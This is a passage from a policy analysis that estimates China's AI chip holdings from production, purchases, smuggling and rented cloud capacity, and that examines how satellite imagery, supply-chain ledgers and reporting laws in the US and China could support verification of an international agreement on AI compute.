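All these figures are also based on the chips' theoretical performance. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice, according to McGuire. At that rate the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be worth about 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

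### Which chips do the production figures miss?

Chinese companies have also bought many American chips legally. ChinaTalk estimates these purchases at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The largest group is 1.5 million Nvidia H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules, and gave it little arithmetic power but fast memory. These H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e, which understates their value for running finished models.

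The range is narrow because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales to China in their accounts. Analysts still differ on the number of chips. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025 alone, while ChinaTalk's figures for the main Nvidia models add up to about 1.9 million since 2020. IDC probably includes weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out.

The legal total has grown since. Kessler confirmed on 14 July 2026 that H200s had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. The US government reportedly limits each customer to 75,000 H200s. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100.

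Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

To estimate smuggling from the export side, Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations. The cases it found involve the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and two of them account for most of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI also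 has to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of black-market dealers by the volume each handles, using reporters' interviews with sellers. The median is about 700,000 H100e, compared with about 530,000 from the export cases. The overlap suggests that the estimate is roughly the right size, but both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find.

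ChinaTalk separately estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million, based on an earlier study for 2024 and a simulation for 2025. The news that prosecutors had announced the Supermicro case was alone enough to make Zakaria raise his median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide a cruder check. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. The gap is consistent with smuggling. Official Chinese figures helped reveal the trade because selling the banned chips is legal inside China.

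Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and among the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These arrangements were legal at the time.

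*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds on the compute that China rents. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports and company statements. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts the chips of companies that don't rent them out, those sold to China, and those reserved for leading US developers. After further deductions, about 9 million remain that Chinese customers could conceivably rent. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

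American companies hold most of the missing information here. Zakaria asked the four major US cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either. It is therefore unclear how much computing power Alibaba can use, partly because its American suppliers keep this information private.

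US rules had placed few restrictions on this trade. In *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony in June, Feith (2026) described another gap that had apparently let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips outright. The Commerce Department had said on 31 May that such sales need a licence.

A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule may reduce how much computing power Chinese companies rent. It could also give Washington its first systematic information on who rents what, because applicants would have to identify their Chinese customers. Beijing and the public might not see those applications.

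### How much computing power does China have in total?

Zakaria's count adds the four sources together:

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
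| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* (2026), by Nick Corvino, starts from the work Chinese AI systems do. Corvino estimates that serving chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. He assumes the chips serving users are busy 55 per cent of the time, so 237,000 ÷ 0.55 gives about 431,000 H100e installed. Training needs another 128,000 or so, bringing the minimum to about 558,000.

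Corvino then assumes that only 20 per cent of China's fleet is in use at any moment, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. The result would be 1.9 million at 30 per cent and 5.6 million at 10 per cent.

The two authors did not share their results until both had finished, but their agreement is weak evidence. The 20 per cent figure largely determines the result of the calculation, and it comes largely from conversations. The method may also count some idle time twice, since Corvino already allowed for idle chips when he divided by 55 per cent. He acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

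A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese officials' figures usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. The categories in Zakaria's article other than rented chips add up to 1.8 million H100e, so the official figure is plausible for chips inside China. But no one can tell from a single national total how much any company holds or whether the total includes smuggled chips.

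Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China. In April it had put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, but that figure left out smuggled chips and most Chinese brands. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's separate data on verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque.

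Outsiders know considerably less about China's chips than about those of Google or Meta, as measured by the ratio of the top of each estimate's interval to the bottom. Epoch AI's ratio is 1.4 for Google's fleet and 1.5 for Meta's, while the ratio for China's total is 2.7 in Zakaria's count and 2.9 in Corvino's. The difference varies with the kind of chip. China's legal purchases are known about as well as Google's fleet, because in both cases listed suppliers publish their revenue. Outsiders can also know nearly as little about who uses the chips within US companies as they do about China's total. Epoch AI's ratio for Google DeepMind is 2.5.

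The greater difference is that the Chinese estimates cover a whole country. Epoch AI gives separate figures for Google, Meta and other large US companies but puts every Chinese owner into one category. Huawei's output doesn't reveal the size of its fleet, because it sells many of its chips and nobody outside the company knows reliably how many it keeps. To estimate Alibaba's fleet, analysts would have to divide China's Nvidia purchases, T-Head's sales and perhaps some of the smuggled chips among buyers who mostly do not disclose what they bought. If Beijing declared that Alibaba had 200,000 H100e, or 600,000, Washington would have little public evidence for rejecting either number.

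## What can each country see without the other's help?

Governments have sources beyond what companies publish. Large numbers of AI chips need buildings with heavy electrical and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph those buildings in any country. The chips come from a few factories, many of them outside both the US and China, so analysts can compare the factories' output with the chips they can locate.

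### How do analysts assess a data centre from orbit?

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating how much computing power a data centre holds. Its analysts work mainly from commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

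The analysts first have to find the building. They usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post that narrows the search to a city or county, and they seldom scan a whole country. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there from their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

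Analysts then check that the building is not a warehouse or a factory. A rack of Nvidia's recent chips is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical data centre rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes the resulting heat usually extends outside the building, as rows of boxes with fans on top. Analysts also look for a line of backup generators and for a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables leaving them are still visible.

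Analysts use the cooling equipment to estimate IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers themselves:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, size and fans. At one building on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

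The last step converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power rating of one chip × overhead)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to account for the other equipment the chips need, such as memory and networking. A site with 100 MW of IT power would therefore hold about 57,500 of these chips if each were rated at 1 kilowatt. Analysts can't see which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

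Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same cases, so the comparison is a weak test of the model's accuracy.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model estimated 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, though a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

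### What do the images of Horinger show?

Huawei owns an AI data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's page *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026.

Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Buildings in the west and south zones later gained enough cooling for AI chips, while those in the north zone did not. By June 2025 one building was complete, and satellite images showed coloured smears across some of its cooling fans. A satellite's camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear. The analysts concluded that the building was operating and credited it with 42 MW and 19,000 H100e.

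In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers, but the analysts did not yet count it because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising from the towers. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the site to 170 MW.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips at the site. It assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, based on a reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area. The table shows how the estimate changes if one assumption is wrong. The comparisons with other sites use the power and computing figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and its figures for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which is the largest in the world.

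| Assumption | Computing power at Horinger (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 81,000 |
| IT power is really 121 MW | 58,000 |
| IT power is really 238 MW | 113,000 |
| Half the racks are occupied | 53,000 |
| All the racks are occupied | 107,000 |
| 170 MW of chips as efficient as Google's at Omaha | 143,000 |
| 170 MW of chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 201,000 |

The type of chip matters most. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100e from each megawatt, while Horinger gets only about 480, so two buildings could look identical from above even if one had two and a half times the computing power.

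The assumption is fairly safe at Horinger, because Huawei makes AI chips and has strong reasons to use them. It would be much less safe at an Alibaba site, which might hold Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled ones, chips from Alibaba's own T-Head or a mixture. An image published by the Federation of American Scientists clearly shows the main halls of an Alibaba data centre in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, but not what is inside them.

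Images also can't show who uses the chips or what they use them for. A building used to train a new model may look the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative", and notes that cloud companies often keep their rental arrangements for particular sites secret. Spinning fans show that a building is running, but not how hard its chips are working. Data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance.

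Even so, the images give a rough minimum for Huawei's fleet, which its accounts do not. If Beijing declared that Huawei had 20,000 H100e in total, Washington could point to the images of Horinger as evidence that it had more.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Horinger is very large, but in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, ask how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. They argue that to enforce a limit on AI computing, governments would have to prevent rule-breaking on monitored chips, track newly made chips, and find existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if the amount of computing power that matters gets smaller.

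The estimated lower limit for reliable detection is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. A data centre of that size fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the US, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A data centre with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

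There are also many more small sites to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW and between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single program, which Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the results do not show whether the program can detect data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, more effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which would matter to anyone searching a country the size of China.

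The detection limit is based on electrical power, so the computing power it corresponds to depends on the chips' efficiency. At Horinger's efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100e of Ascend chips would need about 21 MW, twice the detection limit. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, Chinese sites are easier to find than American ones with the same computing power. This advantage for the United States will shrink if Chinese companies obtain more efficient chips.

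The remaining methods work less well without the other country's help. Electricity records could reveal a building that draws a steady load day and night, but the utility would have to provide them. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion about a particular site but can't be used to search a whole country.

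These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide, but describe their study of concealment as limited.

In practice, Epoch AI has located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of the total to particular companies, without necessarily knowing where the chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not.

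Koopmanschap and Barten label these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is H100e. The figures match the shares of the world total that Epoch AI gives for Google and China only when read as H100e.

The 15 per cent figure for the database's coverage is out of date. It dates from November 2025, according to TechSpot, which mistook it for the share that analysts had missed. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A small public research group tripled its coverage in about a year, so many of the sites missing in 2025 could have been found if anyone had looked for them. But most of the sites in the database are in the US.

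### Can analysts count chips from the factory instead?

Analysts can also look for hidden chips by subtracting the number they can account for from the number the world's factories have made. If factories have made 1 million chips and analysts can account for 960,000, 40,000 are missing. But if the production figure could be wrong by 5 per cent either way, the true number missing could be anywhere from zero to 90,000.

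In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. They point out that most data centres do little or no AI work and that some hold sensitive government systems, so inspecting them all would be slow and politically difficult. AI chip production, by their count, depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

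Production is even more concentrated at some stages. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the world's advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US are the only large suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Because every leading AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, analysts can check an estimate of one against the others. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns each component to the quarter in which a manufacturer used it, so that supply and demand cover the same period.

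The public ledger can already show who bought most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100e to an owner, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. But the ledger assigns 1.12 million H100e to China without identifying the companies or buildings that hold them, and that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Nvidia recorded the smuggled chips as sales, so the ledger presumably counts them as belonging to buyers outside China.

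A ledger based on supplier records can also be wrong if customers lie. Huawei obtained TSMC dies through intermediaries, and TSMC's records would have listed those dies under the intermediaries' names.

Chips made inside China are much harder to count because foreign suppliers' records cover less of the process. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips Chinese companies have made differ by 540,000 H100e, more than six times Horinger's total. Data on imported memory have helped analysts narrow such estimates, but they will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

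But a large percentage error in an estimate of China's output may represent little computing power compared with America's output. The 0.88 million H100e that Huawei may produce in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI, which implies that Nvidia's exceeds 22 million. A 30 per cent error in Huawei's figure would be about 264,000 H100e, while a 3 per cent error in Nvidia's would be at least 660,000. Chinese analysts could therefore count American chips much more accurately, in percentage terms, than American analysts count Chinese ones, and still be unsure about a larger amount of computing power.

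### Which country has the better view?

Both countries have reconnaissance satellites and can buy commercial images, but China can also use US permit records. Data centres in the US normally need air-quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel. The permits list the generators and their capacity, and the applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. Many local governments put these documents online.

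Epoch AI had six sources on power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch's analysts settled on 147 MW. Memphis's utility published a satellite image that marks two of the substations supplying Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in the city, and gives their capacities.

The American press, campaigners and courts also reveal information about US data centers. Permits were available for 15 temporary gas turbines at xAI's Colossus, but photographs taken from a plane in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Beijing could refuse permission for a similar flight over Horinger.

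American analysts have fewer documents to work with in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve left China out of a chart of AI data centres planned through 2030 because they had too little information on its projects. But some information becomes public. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in late December 2026, partly because a local government announced in September that the developer had filed completion papers for it. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that DeepSeek plans a site of about 1,000 MW at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

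The US has better access to suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are based in places that depend on American military support, and Micron is American. US officials can press these companies for customer records, and US prosecutors have exposed some of the smuggling into China. Chinese officials can read the companies' public accounts but would find it harder to get their private records, and might doubt any that the US passed on. But they can ask SMIC and Huawei what they have produced, which US officials can only estimate.

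China probably has the advantage in human intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that security at leading US laboratories is lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on watching its own people. It also says the US benefits because Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, so foreigners can study them. Analysts can learn something about a developer's abilities from an open model, but little about how many chips the developer owns.

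On the public evidence, China can see more about where American chips are, and the US can see more about the foreign chips and components that enter China. Neither can learn much from outside about how the other's companies use their chips. Secret intelligence could shift this comparison in either country's favor.

### Is observation too weak to rely on?

Some researchers doubt that outside observation can support an agreement. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images show little about the number of chips in a building, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images don't show what is indoors but argues that they allow broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on companies' claims.

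Its examples support a modest version of that claim. Estimates of Colossus's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. A range that wide could not show whether xAI had 10 per cent more chips than it declared, but it would show that a declaration of 50 MW was false. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have been nearly complete until August.

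Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the US and China deter each other from building a dominant AI system by threatening to sabotage it. Each country would need to know how close the other was to building one. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better methods can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms, surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report in time, or be spread across too many laboratories for them to follow. Spying could also provoke the other side, since agents monitoring a rival can steal from it.

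These are serious problems for a policy of sabotage, because a false alarm could start a conflict and a missed warning could leave one country dominant. An agreement on chips would require less of its observers, who would need to know how many chips exist and where they are, but not how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough. If they found a suspicious building, they could first ask for an explanation. But the objection about methods still applies to the agreement, since no one could have predicted R1 even from a perfect count of chips.

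Scher and Thiergart note that developers are getting better at training one model across several distant data centres, which makes chips harder to count. A government that wanted to hide 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings. Each building would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could afford to split the work this way even if it were 30 per cent more expensive.

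Their answer is to follow the chips from the factory. Dividing 100,000 chips among 20 buildings makes the buildings harder to find, but all of the chips are still missing from the ledger. This method works well for chips that depend on TSMC and the three memory makers, provided someone can trace them after the first sale. It works badly for chips made entirely in China, because the uncertainty about how many exist is several times larger than 100,000 H100e. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for Chinese-made chips in small buildings.

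Observation would also be more useful if governments declared their data centres to each other. At present, an American analyst who finds a 20 MW building in Inner Mongolia with rows of cooling towers learns only that China has another data centre. If China had given the United States a list of sites, the analyst could check whether the building was on it.

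## Could each government declare its companies' chips credibly?

A government's list of declared data centres would help foreign analysts only if the government knew which chips its companies held and reported them honestly. Companies own most AI chips, so each government would have to start from figures that those companies would rather keep private.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call a state that has to demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and a state that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under an agreement on chips, Washington and Beijing would each have to be both. A Prover's declaration is credible if it passes four tests:

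- Knowledge: the government has the numbers.
- Compulsion: it can make a company report them.
- Checking: it can find out whether the company's report is true.
- Belief: the other government has good reason to accept the result.

A government can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might have excellent figures that nobody abroad believes, or it might have a good reputation but no figures to declare.

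### Does Washington know how many chips American companies hold?

The US government has tried once to collect this information. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of machines joined by a fast network to work on one job. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning very capable models.

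BIS proposed in September 2024 to follow the survey with quarterly reports. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS if it had a qualifying cluster or expected to acquire one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and another 14 days to correct any incomplete answers.

These reports could have left out much of a company's fleet. They covered a cluster only if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, or 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Halden, the hypothetical company with data centres of 30,000, 20,000 and 50,000 H100e, would probably have had nothing to report unless very fast links joined its sites. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

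The rule didn't mention chip counts either. It listed questions about training plans, security, safety tests and who held the finished models, though BIS could have added others.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but they are probably out of date, since Google alone bought about 4 million TPUs in 2024 and 2025.

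Nothing has replaced the order's reporting duty. A selective tracker of AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists only one enacted federal law, which concerns deepfakes. A draft House bill would make developers report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. Three states have gone further than Congress, with laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires a developer to say how many chips it has.

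Federal officials are collecting more information about electricity. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre of 1 megawatt (MW) or more. About 1,400 companies or sites would have to respond, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency had begun with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. In EIA's letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, its administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey.

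The new survey would cover energy use and how the sites operate, starting in 2027, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more. A Senate bill introduced in July would require data centres of 25 MW or more to disclose their power, water and backup generators, and the government would publish the results. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. One of the bill's tax provisions applies only to sites with at least one GPU, but owners would not have to disclose how many they had.

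The US government asks more about chips when they leave the country. The export rule of 19 November covers chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, but only above a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 = 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

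| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Approximate H100e | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and proposed rule | Revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | Location and computing power |
| Utilities' list of large customers | Approved | 50 MW | 59,000 | Electricity demand |
| Senate data-centre bill | Introduced | 25 MW | 30,000 | Power, water, backup generators |
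| EIA survey | Proposed | 1 MW | 1,200 | Energy use and operations |
| Export rule | In force | 12 million units of processing performance | 760 | Computing power supplied to Chinese companies |

The conversions from megawatts assume that all the power goes to chips as efficient as those at SpaceX's Colossus 2, so they are upper limits.

The export rule also requires exporters to report certain chip shipments to US-owned users in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around export restrictions. As a side effect, the Commerce Department may soon have better records of some American companies' chips in Malaysia than of their chips in the United States.

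A strict agreement would need much finer records than any of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. The threshold in the 2023 order was about 6,000 times higher.

### Could Washington make companies report?

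BIS based its 2024 survey on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The act allows the government to demand records, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "premises or property". On paper, officials could use these powers to compel a report and check it. Five US companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so officials would need to question only a few firms. BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, and another president could probably obtain a first set of figures about as quickly.

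The figures would be harder to check, because BIS's proposed rule relied on written questions and had no procedure for visiting data centres. Officials could compare a company's answers with delivery records from Nvidia and Broadcom, and a company that knowingly lied to a federal agency would risk prosecution. But nobody has used the act to count AI chips.

The act is also an uncertain basis for a long agreement. Its power to gather information is tied to national defence, and a company might argue in court that a declaration to China has a different purpose. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and the information-gathering power is not among the permanent provisions listed in CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research service. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense,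 a budget watchdog, and CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as their next expiry date. In November, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a new survey of about 500 manufacturers, according to Newsroom America, which suggests that the survey power is still in use.

Even if US officials had the figures, they could not simply send them to Beijing. The act prohibits the government from disclosing confidential information that companies supply, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. A president could argue that this exception applied because an agreement depended on the disclosure, but companies would probably sue.

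Other laws would cause similar difficulties. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may have to compensate a company for taking its property if the government discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

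The companies could reasonably object that a list of Google's chips by site, for example, would reveal its costs, its plans and perhaps its customers to a competitor, since Beijing might pass the list to Alibaba or Huawei. The US government could avoid this by declaring only a national total, but Chinese inspectors would then have no figure to compare with what they found at a particular site. There is a legal problem too, because the government has the power to collect the numbers but no clear right to share them. Congress could solve most of that problem with a law that authorised specific disclosures and required companies to report truthfully, as it did for chemical companies in the 1990s.

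### What does Beijing know about its companies' chips?

Chinese officials plan computing power as a national resource, much as they plan electricity or railways. In 2022 the government designated eight regional hubs and ten data-centre clusters, including Horinger, under a programme to move computing work to western regions where land and power are cheap. The industry ministry publishes national totals for computing capacity and runs a platform that monitors it. By August 2025, ten provincial-level regions had connected their own platforms to the ministry's.

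Officials also learn about data centres before construction. Rules issued in 2023 require a separate energy review for most projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average load of about 570 kilowatts (5,000,000 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours), enough for only about 270 H100e at Horinger's efficiency. Beijing therefore already routinely gets information about sites smaller than those in the proposed American survey. But an energy review shows a building's expected power needs, and the owner may install different chips later.

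The Chinese government also has more ways to put pressure on companies. The Statistics Law requires organisations to answer official surveys truthfully. Many companies have Communist Party committees, which give Beijing a channel inside the firm, although a private company's party secretary is often one of its own executives. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres in early construction to remove foreign chips. Officials with that power could presumably also require a data centre to count its chips.

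The published figures still fall far short of a register, which would list each server or batch of chips with its model, serial numbers, owner, location and installation date. China's national total is a single speed in operations per second, which very different fleets could produce. The official figure for the end of 2025, 1.59 million petaflops, could represent about 1.6 million H100s, 2.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 4.7 million of the older 910Bs.

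The total also depends on the kind of arithmetic used to measure it. The industry ministry put China's AI computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024 and 788 exaflops in the middle of 2025 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). The ministry had apparently switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do many times faster, so the increase does not mean that Chinese companies had installed nearly nine times as many chips in six months.

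A national total can be right even when the figures behind it are wrong. If one province overstates its capacity by 100,000 H100e and another hides the same amount, the errors cancel out. An inspector who found 10,000 chips in a warehouse could check their serial numbers against a register, but could not tell whether a national total included them.

In May 2025, the ministry announced a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers so that customers could find and rent capacity across the country. This could become the start of a register, but it is designed for computing power offered for rent, and a developer might keep its most important cluster entirely for its own use.

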